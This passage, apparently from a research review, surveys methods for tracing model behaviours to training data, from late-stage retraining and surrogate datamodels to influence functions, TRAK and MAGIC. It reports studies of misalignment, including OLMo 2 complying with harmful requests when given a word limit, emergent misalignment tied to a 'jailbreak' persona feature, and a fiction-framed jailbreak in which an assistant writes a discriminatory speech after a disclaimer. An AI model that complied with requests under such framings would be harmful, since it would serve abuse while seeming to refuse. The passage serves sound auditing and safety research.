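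Retraining only the last stage saves less compute if that stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. For a four-billion-parameter model in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning took about 1.5 hours on four GPUs, and reinforcement learning took 17 to 19 hours on the same machine. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the final reinforcement learning run for its 32-billion-parameter model took 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 12% of what the main pretraining phase took.

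### The question these runs answer

Let P be the pretraining data behind the checkpoint and L the late data, so that the target behaviour is f(x; P, L). For a set of documents R, late-stage runs can estimate

f(x; P, L without R) − f(x; P, L)

This is the effect of removing R from the late data, given everything the model had already learned. An audit of pretraining data asks for a different quantity:

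f(x; P without R, L) − f(x; P, L)

No number of late-stage runs from one checkpoint can estimate it, because P is the same in all of them.

Suppose R is a collection of stories about deceptive AI systems, with copies in both the pretraining data and the midtraining data. These invented figures are rates of misaligned answers:

| | Stories in the late data | No stories in the late data |
|---|---|---|
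| Stories in the pretraining data | 8% | 7% |
| No stories in the pretraining data | 6% | 1% |

An auditor who retrains only the last stage sees only the top row, and would conclude that the stories raise the rate by one percentage point. Removing the stories from both stages would cut the rate by seven points. The model can learn the behaviour from the copies in either stage, so removing them from only one has little effect.

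Tice and colleagues found that when they added documents, late changes brought most of the benefit. This suggests that late-stage runs could substitute for full ones, but it doesn't show that removing a document late has the same effect as never having trained on it.

A shared checkpoint does have an advantage for someone investigating one particular model. If the runs start from that model's own checkpoint, the pretraining seed is the same in all of them, so it adds no noise. The estimates then describe the late data's effect on this model, rather than its average effect across the models a developer might have pretrained. The effect may differ if training starts from another checkpoint, even one pretrained on the same data.

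### Surrogates fitted on fine-tuning runs

Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, fitted an early surrogate of this kind to find which extra tasks help a model learn a target task and which ones harm it. They adapted the method of Ilyas and colleagues, with extra tasks in place of training items. Each run trained a model on the target task and a random subset of the extra tasks, such as five of them, and the regression predicted the loss on held-out examples of the target task. A task with a low weight tends to reduce that loss, so the researchers kept every task whose weight fell below a threshold and trained a final model on those.

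They fine-tuned BERT on tasks from 25 language datasets, trained text classifiers on noisy labels from several sources, and predicted income from census data with a tiny network that had no pretraining. Across 16 target tasks from these three settings, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.8. The regression needed at most about eight runs per extra task. For 24 extra tasks, that is fewer than 200 runs, compared with almost 17 million possible combinations of them. The procedure took no more than 145 hours on one graphics processor.

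The same design would work for auditing fine-tuning data, with data sources in place of tasks and the rate of misaligned answers in place of the loss. But eight runs per source may not be enough if the effects are small compared with the noise.

Later work in the same line of research replaces most of the training runs with estimates. It computes gradients once at the pretrained weights and uses them to approximate the result of fine-tuning on each subset. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) reports that such estimates closely matched real fine-tuning on 50 random sets of three tasks, for models with one to eight billion parameters.

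Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, also changed the form of the surrogate, so that it can represent interactions:

g(s) = Σⱼ cⱼ exp(−γ d(s, sⱼ))

Here s is the inclusion vector of a new subset, sⱼ is that of a subset whose result is known or estimated, and d is the number of tasks on which the two differ. The regression chooses the coefficients cⱼ. Subsets similar to the new one therefore count most, and no task has a fixed effect. For a small transformer that the researchers trained on modular arithmetic, this method raised the LDS from 0.18 to 0.30 for addition and from 0.44 to 0.52 for a quadratic formula. They also applied it to a model with eight billion parameters, but varied the examples in a prompt instead of training the model.

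In the arithmetic experiments, the linear surrogate's fit also depended on the training method. With ordinary gradient descent, the surrogate's LDS fell to 0.01 as training went on and the loss surface curved more sharply. Two training methods that limit curvature kept the LDS fairly steady. Developers don't normally choose a training method to make attribution easier, so an auditor should test a linear surrogate on new subsets before relying on its weights.

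Luo and colleagues' surrogate has the less demanding task of predicting a fine-tuned model's MMLU score from 24 measurements, including the dataset's size, its repetitiveness and the behaviour of the loss over the first 100 training steps. On 370 new runs, its typical error was 1.47 percentage points. A developer can use the predictions to decide whether a run is worth finishing, but not to trace a result to particular documents, because the inputs don't record which documents were in the dataset.

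None of these surrogates predicted an unsafe behaviour. To study unsafe behaviours, researchers have mostly ranked the last-stage data by a score that takes less compute than fitting a regression, removed the top-ranked examples, and retrained to see whether the behaviour goes away.

### Preference data that taught harmful compliance

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused requests such as one to write false information about a competitor. After preference training, it often complied, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

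Preference training used 378,000 pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. They averaged the difference in activations between complying with and refusing 150 harmful requests to get a direction for the behaviour. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

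They changed the data in three ways, each time repeating preference training from the same checkpoint:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in the top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower scores in mathematics or instruction following. Only the removals measure the pairs' counterfactual effect as an auditor would define it, because swapping the answers also trains the model to refuse.

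This is good evidence of a cause, because the behaviour was rare before the stage, common after it, and much less common when the researchers repeated the stage without 8% of the data. Once the direction was known, ranking the pairs took about 12 H100-hours, or roughly $30. A gradient-based ranking took 128 H100-hours. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with that ranking reduced the behaviour less, though the gradient-based ranking did better for the smallest removal the researchers tried.

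### Bad examples mixed with good ones

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They ranked the examples with several methods, including their own, which estimates each example's influence on an internal direction for a trait such as "evil" instead of on a particular answer.

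Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining lowered the model's "evil" score on all four datasets, although the simplest ranking methods sometimes failed on the dataset of mathematical mistakes. Training on only the top-ranked examples raised the score. For insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a score of about 1 out of 100, and training on only the top-ranked examples produced a score about ten times higher.

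Another experiment used a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter base model on all of it raised a capability score from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that looked safest gave the same capability score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The method that chose this 5% compares each example's activations with the direction for the trait and ran about 20 times faster than influence functions.

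A smaller training set also means fewer training steps, which could by itself keep a model closer to its harmless starting point. The unchanged capability score is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. But even training on the full dataset raised the "evil" score by less than two points out of 100, so there was little harm to remove.

### Bad examples with unequal effects

In a dataset that is entirely bad advice, one might expect every example to matter about equally. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways:

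| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the highest estimated influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest estimated influence | almost 55% |

Each filtering result is an average of 12 runs, from four random initialisations and three data orders. If every filter has 12 runs and s is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.41s. A five-point difference is therefore more than three standard errors if s is below about four points. Averaging 12 runs guards against seed noise much better than the single runs common in pretraining experiments, but it was feasible only because the runs were so short.

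The whole ranking was informative, not just its two ends. When the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential gave one about 20 points lower. A classifier for harmful text ranked the examples less well, and removing the examples it scored as most harmful made no significant difference.

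The same experiments show that a linear datamodel could fail badly here. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. A datamodel fitted on larger subsets would therefore estimate almost no average effect per example. It would predict a misalignment rate near 45% even with all the bad advice removed, when the actual rate before fine-tuning was below 5%. Any few hundred of the bad examples are enough to produce the behaviour, so a surrogate can capture their combined effect only if some of the runs it is fitted on contain almost none of them.

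Rankings also carried over poorly from one model to another. Influence scores from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75–0.85. Scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3–0.6 on car advice, and sometimes below zero on career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own. An auditor who uses a proxy model to rank fine-tuning data should expect a similar loss of accuracy.

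### When filtering does no better than chance

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee report a much less successful attempt. They chose seven behaviours that were stronger in OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning than before it: using bold text, giving both sides of an argument, referring to ethical theories, leaning liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests.

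To make retraining affordable, they fine-tuned a low-rank adapter on a 1% sample of the original data, about 25,000 examples. They then scored every example for each behaviour in several ways:

- A language model read the example and judged whether it would encourage the behaviour.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, scored the example for signs of the behaviour.
- A comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning measured whether the example had shifted them in the same direction as the behaviour.
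- EK-FAC, a form of influence function, estimated the example's effect from gradients.

Each method was tested by removing the examples it ranked in the top 10% or 25%, retraining the adapter, and comparing the result with removing the same number at random. For most behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the model used such phrases just as often after retraining without the top 10%. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

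One training run that removed examples with the probe barely turned the model into an assistant. The model made fewer references to ethical theories, but it also scored like the original checkpoint on every other behaviour. An auditor who measured only references to ethical theories would have wrongly credited the filtering for the reduction.

Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples chosen by the probe or the judge made the model refuse less. Rosser and Lee also tested adding refusal examples. Training a model only on coding problems did not increase refusals, but the refusals came back when they added the top 25% of the refusal examples to its training data.

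The scoring methods themselves were not useless. Rosser and Lee tried them on a planted case, a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They removed half of the mixture each time:

| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
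| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than comparing activations did, but left twice as much misalignment. Perhaps it missed the examples with the strongest effects, which would fit the findings of Paulo and colleagues. Variation between random seeds could also explain part of the gap.

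The planted case is easy for a judge because risky financial advice looks nothing like ordinary conversation. But it shows that the methods can find a cause confined to one recognisable part of the late data, so their failure on the other behaviours suggests that those behaviours had no such cause.

### Behaviours that fine-tuning brings out

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations and favour the second. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through small effects spread over nearly all the examples, so no filter can remove them. Or the model may have already learned the behaviours as part of one or more assistant characters, and fine-tuning only makes it act as an assistant more consistently.

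A simple formula shows how it would work:

rate of behaviour = share of answers given as an assistant × rate of the behaviour in those answers

In their test, 14.5% of the checkpoint's answers were usable and in the role of an assistant, compared with 49% of the fine-tuned model's. Suppose both models validate the user's feelings in 60% of such answers and never otherwise. The overall rate of validation would then rise from about 9% to 29% only because more answers passed the test. Training on almost any conversations could have produced that rise, so removing the ones that mention feelings would change nothing, even though fine-tuning would seem to have taught the behaviour.

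Several of their results fit this account. Training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems brought out most of the behaviours. Removing data in order of the judge's scores for giving both sides reduced that behaviour no faster than removing data at random. Starting the checkpoint's reasoning with the word "Okay" closed the whole gap for some behaviours. A sizeable gap remained for bold text, validation and refusal, the three behaviours that coding problems brought out least.

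The account is plausible for OLMo 3 in particular, because its midtraining data already included instructions and worked reasoning, some of it from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Kowal and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using an older base model, because the newer version could already follow instructions well without any fine-tuning.

Rosser and Lee also started from a checkpoint saved before midtraining, which could hardly act as an assistant. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better from this checkpoint, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow set of problems reproduced the behaviours less fully. This suggests that part of what fine-tuning brought out in the midtrained model came from midtraining. But filtering still had less effect than they expected, so the rest may come from pretraining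 or from the small effects of many fine-tuning examples.

For a datamodel, this means that near-zero weights across the late data don't show that the training data is harmless, because the behaviour may come from the checkpoint. Before starting a pool of late-stage runs, an auditor should test the checkpoint with prompts that encourage it to answer as an assistant. If the behaviour is already there, the model probably didn't learn it from the late data.

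This study's results may not generalise far. The adapter was small, and the model gave usable answers only half as often as the published version, which did so 98% of the time. Full fine-tuning on 100 times as much data might teach behaviours that the short version only brings out. With 100 questions per behaviour, a rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. The researchers picked the seven behaviours by hand, and most were general chatbot habits. An unusual and harmful behaviour might be easier to trace, as it was in OLMo 2.

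### Fine-tuning on pretraining documents

Even if the cause lies in pretraining, researchers can use late-stage runs indirectly, by fine-tuning a finished model on suspicious documents from a pretraining corpus and seeing whether the behaviour appears. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this for emergent misalignment.

They built on work by OpenAI's researchers, who had used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable parts called features. OpenAI's researchers found features in GPT-4o for misaligned characters, or personas, that became more active when narrow fine-tuning made the model broadly misaligned. If a model has such features before fine-tuning, it must have learned them in an earlier stage of training.

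Vetter and colleagues looked for the text behind these features in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned four open models, with seven to 27 billion parameters, on harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions became misaligned.
2. They found the features whose activity had risen most compared with models trained on good advice, and artificially strengthened some of them in well-behaved models. One feature, for a harmful "jailbreak" character, made 62% of a model's answers misaligned.
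3. They ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated the features that had this effect. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces.
4. They fine-tuned models on the top pages, with a suitable user's question added before each one.

The last step did not reliably produce misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, and training on 1,000 of these raised the rate to 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Training the same model on questions and answers based on random pages gave a rate of 4.0%, so the content of the pages mattered as well as the format.

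Even a clear success would have shown only that the documents can produce the behaviour. In the earlier notation, with R for the documents, this kind of experiment measures

f(x; P, R) − f(x; P, nothing)

where P still contains everything the model learned in pretraining. An auditor wants to know what would have happened if R had been missing from P, and the two answers can differ widely.

Suppose a model learned to imitate villains from a million stories. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 of them might make it act like a villain, but removing the same 1,000 from pretraining would change almost nothing, because 999,000 others would remain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may only attach a character learned in pretraining to the role of the assistant, without teaching the model anything about villains. In that case, fine-tuning on newly written stories could have the same effect,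 even though those stories could not have caused anything the model learned in pretraining.

In fine-tuning, the model also sees the documents all together, just before the test, whereas in pretraining they are scattered among trillions of other tokens, and later training may weaken their effect. Vetter and colleagues also had to use a substitute corpus, because the developers of their four models have not published the pretraining data. Some of the top pages may therefore never have been in the models' actual pretraining data.

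A failure to produce the behaviour is just as hard to interpret. The models in this experiment had already learned to answer questions, and web pages make poor answers, which may be why so much of the output was incoherent. The same pages could still have shaped the features during pretraining, when the models were learning to predict ordinary text.

Vetter and colleagues propose a direct test, adding or removing the documents during pretraining or midtraining, but they could not afford to run it. A developer with checkpoints from partway through pretraining could run part of this test without starting again. For a model like OLMo 3, repeating the last tenth of pretraining and everything after it would take about 790 billion tokens, or $79,000 per run at the price used above. Two runs with the suspect documents and two without would cost about $315,000. Comparing them would show the effect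 of the copies in that last tenth, but not of any copies earlier in pretraining.

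## Can gradient estimates take the place of retraining?

Repeating even the last tenth of pretraining can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a way to estimate a datamodel's weights without retraining would be useful. Gradient-based attribution starts from an existing model and calculates how its parameters would have differed if a document had been missing from its training data.

### The influence formula

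Training looks for parameters that minimise the average loss over n documents. At the minimum, the documents' pulls on each parameter cancel out. If document i is missing, they no longer cancel, and the parameters settle in a slightly different place. Approximating that move to first order gives the effect of removing the document on the target behaviour f:

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The formula has three parts:

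- **The query gradient, ∇f,** lists how quickly the target behaviour changes with each parameter.
- **The training gradient, ∇ℓᵢ,** lists how quickly the loss on document i changes with each parameter, and so how hard the document pulled on it.
- **The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹,** corrects for how firmly the rest of the data holds each parameter in place. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

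The datamodel weight is minus this amount.

Take a model with two parameters, where the curvature of the loss is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1). Leaving out the factor 1/n, two documents would score as follows:

| Document | Training gradient | Score without H⁻¹ | Score with H⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 5 |

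Removing document B has a larger effect than removing document A, even though B has a smaller gradient. This is because B's gradient is on a parameter that little else constrains, while A's is on one that the other documents strongly constrain.

Nobody can compute this formula exactly for a language model. If the model has eight billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) points out that even one document's gradient takes 16 gigabytes for a model of that size. Storing the gradients of a million documents would take 16 petabytes.

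Researchers therefore approximate H. They usually build the approximation from the gradients and apply damping, which adds a small constant to every curvature to avoid dividing by nearly zero. EK-FAC, one of the methods that Rosser and Lee tried on fine-tuning data, also treats each layer separately and builds that layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ numbers with two that hold about 34 million in total.

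The derivation also relies on conditions that language models don't meet. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that it assumes that training has reached a true minimum, and that developers rarely train neural networks that far. The usual remedies, such as damping, make the formula computable but move its answer away from the effect of removing a document and retraining. The formula's estimate is therefore plausible, but checking its accuracy requires retraining.

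### How TRAK simplifies the problem

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, turns the neural network into an ordinary regression:

1. **Linearise the model.** Close to the trained parameters, the model's output is roughly a straight-line function of them. Zhang and colleagues, whose kernel surrogates also use this property, note that it allows efficient estimates of datamodel weights. Each document's gradient then plays the role of its features in a regression.
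2. **Shrink the gradients.** Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix reduces it to a manageable length, while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients.
3. **Apply the regression formula.** Statisticians have a standard formula for how a regression's predictions change when one row of data is missing.
4. **Average over several trained models.** This reduces the seed noise.

If φ(x) is the shortened gradient for the target, φᵢ is the one for document i, and Φ is the table of all the φᵢ, then

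weight of document i ≈ φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for training item i. The last factor gives little weight to items that the model already predicts confidently.

TRAK still averages over a few training runs, but far fewer than the 300,000 used for the original datamodels. In pretraining, where even a second run may be too expensive, researchers can average over checkpoints of the same run instead.

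### Choosing pretraining data

*DsDm* (2024) was the first work to use estimated datamodel weights to choose pretraining data for language models. It frames the task as finding the subset of a document pool that maximises performance on given target tasks under a given training method. A linear datamodel predicts performance as the sum of the chosen documents' weights, so the k documents with the largest weights form the set of size k with the best predicted performance.

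Models trained on the selected data reliably did better on the target tasks. They also did better on other tasks when the targets resembled the tasks the researchers expected the model to face. This is evidence that the weights contain useful information, although even a crude ranking that separates helpful pages from useless ones can improve a model.

Adding up separate scores also ignores overlap between pages. If one page has the highest weight in the pool, a thousand near copies of it will have almost the same weight, so choosing the k largest weights will select them all. Later work has tried to correct for this, and has also shifted from choosing training data to tracing a model's outputs back to it.

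### Billions of parameters and billions of tokens

TrackStar is the gradient method that has been applied to pretraining at the largest scale. It traced outputs of an eight-billion-parameter model back to a pretraining corpus of more than 160 billion tokens, without sampling or filtering the text first. It corrects the gradients for the optimiser, adapts the approximation of H to the task, and scales all gradients to the same length.

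TrackStar was the best of the tested methods at finding text that influenced the model's factual answers, but BM25, a standard keyword search, was better at finding text that stated the facts. Some of the influential text supported an answer less directly, for example by making a name or a type of relation more familiar. The two kinds of search agreed more closely as models grew and were trained on more text.

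"Influenced" here refers only to the result of a tail-patch test, in which researchers train the finished model for one more step on the documents a method ranks highest and measure whether the answer becomes more probable. As in Vetter and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the effect of training on documents again at the end can differ from the effect of never having trained on them.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) extended gradient attribution to a 70-billion-parameter model, but with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples instead of pretraining text. To save storage, they replaced each shortened gradient, a table of numbers, with a product of narrow tables. They processed 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 in about 72 hours on one H200 graphics processor. The stored gradients took 647 gibibytes, and scoring every example for 1,000 queries took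 less than eight minutes.

These figures allow a rough estimate for pretraining. The examples had at most 1,024 tokens each, or about 2.25 billion in total, while OLMo 3's main pretraining used 5.93 trillion. Processing that many tokens at the same speed would take about 190,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $520,000 at the earlier H100 price. That is close to the price of pretraining the model once, as expected, since both require a gradient for every token. It would also need almost two petabytes of storage, or about 230 terabytes with the most compressed version.

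Gradient attribution needs about as much compute as one training run, whereas retraining needs a pool of hundreds or thousands of runs. Researchers can reuse the stored gradients for any behaviour they can express as a query gradient, just as they can reuse a pool of retrained models.

### A jailbreak example in the fine-tuning data

Li and colleagues also describe a small safety audit of OLMo 3. They looked for training examples that two gradient methods ranked first for many queries but a search for similar internal representations did not find. One was a conversation in which the user asks for a discriminatory speech, framed as fiction set in the distant future. The assistant considers the safety problem, adds a disclaimer, and writes the speech.

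The queries that led to this example covered different subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal case about negligence. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a general pattern of adding a disclaimer and then complying. If so, a keyword search would miss this kind of indirect cause.

But they did not remove the example and retrain the model, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They also chose the case after searching for examples that fitted their criteria. The agreement between LoRIF and LoGRA adds little evidence, because LoRIF is a modified version of LoGRA. Rosser and Lee tried to filter behaviours out of the same model family and failed, which is a reason for caution.

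Different kinds of attribution methods can identify different training documents as responsible for a model's behavior. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data. Agreement between methods based on gradients, internal representations and word overlap was low and depended on the task. An auditor who used two kinds of methods would often get two different lists of documents and would need other evidence to choose between them.

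### Removing one example at a time

Retraining can provide that evidence, at least for small models. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on Wikipedia text and computed the LDS with the same 500-run design as Park and colleagues.

| Method | LDS | Time to answer 487 queries |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, best version | 0.34 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 211 seconds |
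| TrackStar | 0.26 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient dot products, without H⁻¹ | 0.06 | 210 seconds |
| Similar internal representations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |

The curvature correction matters, since the score falls to 0.06 without it. But even the best score is low, and seed noise can't be the main reason. If the noise were as large as Vary and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, a perfect method would still score about 0.77 with five models per subset.

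A second test measured exactly what the formula estimates, the effect of removing a single training sequence. The researchers chose 50 sequences at random from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked a different one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order. The researchers then averaged each sequence's measured effect over the seeds and compared it with the average of its estimated influence.

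The mean rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. This is a real signal, because the researchers picked the sequences before computing any scores. But the setting favoured the gradient methods, which could average over 50 trained models, whereas an auditor of a large language model typically has one.

The experiment was feasible only because it was tiny. Each run made three passes over about half a million tokens. All 2,550 runs together processed about four billion tokens, less than 1% of what Tice and colleagues used for a single model.

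Removing larger groups gave clearer effects. For each of ten test passages, the researchers removed the highest- or lowest-ranked training text and retrained with three seeds. Removing the top 1% raised the passage's perplexity by an average of 2.9, and removing the bottom 1% lowered it by 0.7. Larger removals also meant fewer training steps, which caused some of the damage, but removing the bottom quarter still lowered perplexity by 4.2. So a method with a mediocre LDS can still be good at sorting text into helpful and harmful groups.

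### Allowing for redundant documents

In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) tested attribution in a setting closer to real pretraining. They retrained 50-million-parameter models on subsets of a 10-billion-token pool of web pages and measured the loss on five sets of questions. Adding up each document's score predicted the results poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 for TRAK and 0.17 for TracIn, a method that compares gradients at several checkpoints.

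Their own method subtracts a penalty for documents that push the model in the same direction. In simplified form, the predicted benefit of a set T is

Σ aᵢ − λ ‖Σ uᵢ‖²

where both sums run over the documents in T. Here aᵢ is document i's relevance to the target, uᵢ is the direction in which it moves the model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that λ = 1 and every document has a relevance of 3 and a direction of length 1. One document gives 3 − 1 = 2. A second, identical one gives 6 − 4 = 2, so it adds nothing. A document that pushes in an unrelated direction gives 6 − 2 = 4.

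This raised the average correlation to 0.36, which means the method put about 62% of pairs of subsets in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Preparing the scores took about a quarter of a day, compared with 2.2 days for TRAK, and the method could then score 100,000 subsets in five seconds.

Recognising redundancy explains only part of the improvement. When Min and colleagues randomly reassigned the similarities between pairs of documents, the score was still 0.24, compared with 0.09 for relevance alone. The method also depends on some retraining, because the researchers used retrained models' results on development tasks to set the size of each penalty. When they set the penalties on questions about logical reasoning, the correlation for SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 0.42 to 0.33.

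For an audit, the most important result is how the score changes as the subsets come closer to the full dataset. These are the correlations for SciQ:

| Share of the data kept | Relevance only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

When only 1% of the data is missing, the penalties no longer help, though seed noise probably accounts for some of the fall.

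Min and colleagues also used the method to choose training data for a billion-parameter model. The model scored 34.0% on SciQ, compared with 32.0% for one trained on randomly chosen data. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, so the test probably had 256 questions, which would make this a five-question gap. The model also had a slightly lower loss on held-out web text. Neither result shows whether the method can predict the effect of removing data for a model of that size.

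### Following one training run exactly

The methods so far mainly use the finished model or a few checkpoints. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC instead differentiates the target behaviour through every step of one fixed training run.

Give each training item a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss, so that 1 means the item is present and 0 means it is absent. With the seed and the data order fixed, the final behaviour is a function of these weights alone. MAGIC computes its slope with respect to every weight and predicts

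f(w) ≈ f(all weights 1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ

The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with how the behaviour depends on the final parameters. At each earlier step, it computes how the items in that batch affected the behaviour through that step, then how the behaviour depended on the model's state before it. This requires every intermediate state, and storing them all would take too much space for a long run, so the algorithm keeps only a few and recomputes the rest as needed.

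MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect for small removals. When a random 1% of the data was removed, the LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions. TRAK and EK-FAC reached at most about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC predicted the size of the change as well as the order of the subsets. Its accuracy fell as the removals grew towards 20% of the data, because its linear approximation is less accurate further from the starting point.

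Comparing these scores with an ordinary LDS is slightly unfair to the older methods, which estimate an average over seeds. But the comparison still shows that a linear datamodel can be very accurate for a single model, and that much of the error in gradient attribution comes from poor approximations of the slope.

Each target takes three to five times the compute of training the model, which comes to $165,000 to $275,000 for the 6.9-billion-parameter runs priced earlier. A target can be an average over a whole test, so an auditor could study one behaviour with one calculation. This would cost about as much as testing a single suspect source with four runs, and would give a weight for every document.

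Nobody has published this method for pretraining. Ilyas and Engstrom tested language models only in fine-tuning, where the runs are short and begin from pretrained weights. The training has to be smooth, and finding a smooth version of a training recipe can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this ignores the effect of the data in those steps. The target must also be differentiable, so an auditor would have to use something like the probability margin instead of counting misaligned answers. The method also needs a complete record of the run, which outside auditors rarely have.

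### When the formula assumes the wrong optimiser

Methods that need less computation approximate this backward calculation. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from describing the training procedure incorrectly, errors from the straight-line approximation, and errors from the computer, such as rounding. The errors from the computer were small.

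The largest error in how existing formulas describe training is that they assume plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Developers almost always use AdamW, which carries over momentum from earlier steps and scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Removing an example from one step therefore changes later steps in ways that the formulas leave out.

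Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and checked it by retraining. For each example, they left it out of one training step, finished the run, and measured the change in loss. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes.

| Model and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
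| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

GPT-2 was further pretrained on a small collection of Wikipedia text, and Llama was fine-tuned on instructions. The correction roughly doubled the correlation in most of these cases.

The remaining error came mostly from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps follow the curve less closely, and with the number of steps left after the example, because the errors build up. Both are problems for pretraining, where the learning rate is usually higher than in fine-tuning and an early document may have hundreds of thousands of steps after it. The estimates would probably be least reliable for documents near the start of training, where Minder and colleagues found that some data had its greatest effect.

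The researchers also derived an estimate of this error that requires no retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If the correlation is as high in longer runs, an auditor could use a similar estimate to decide which scores to distrust.

### Facts repeated across many documents

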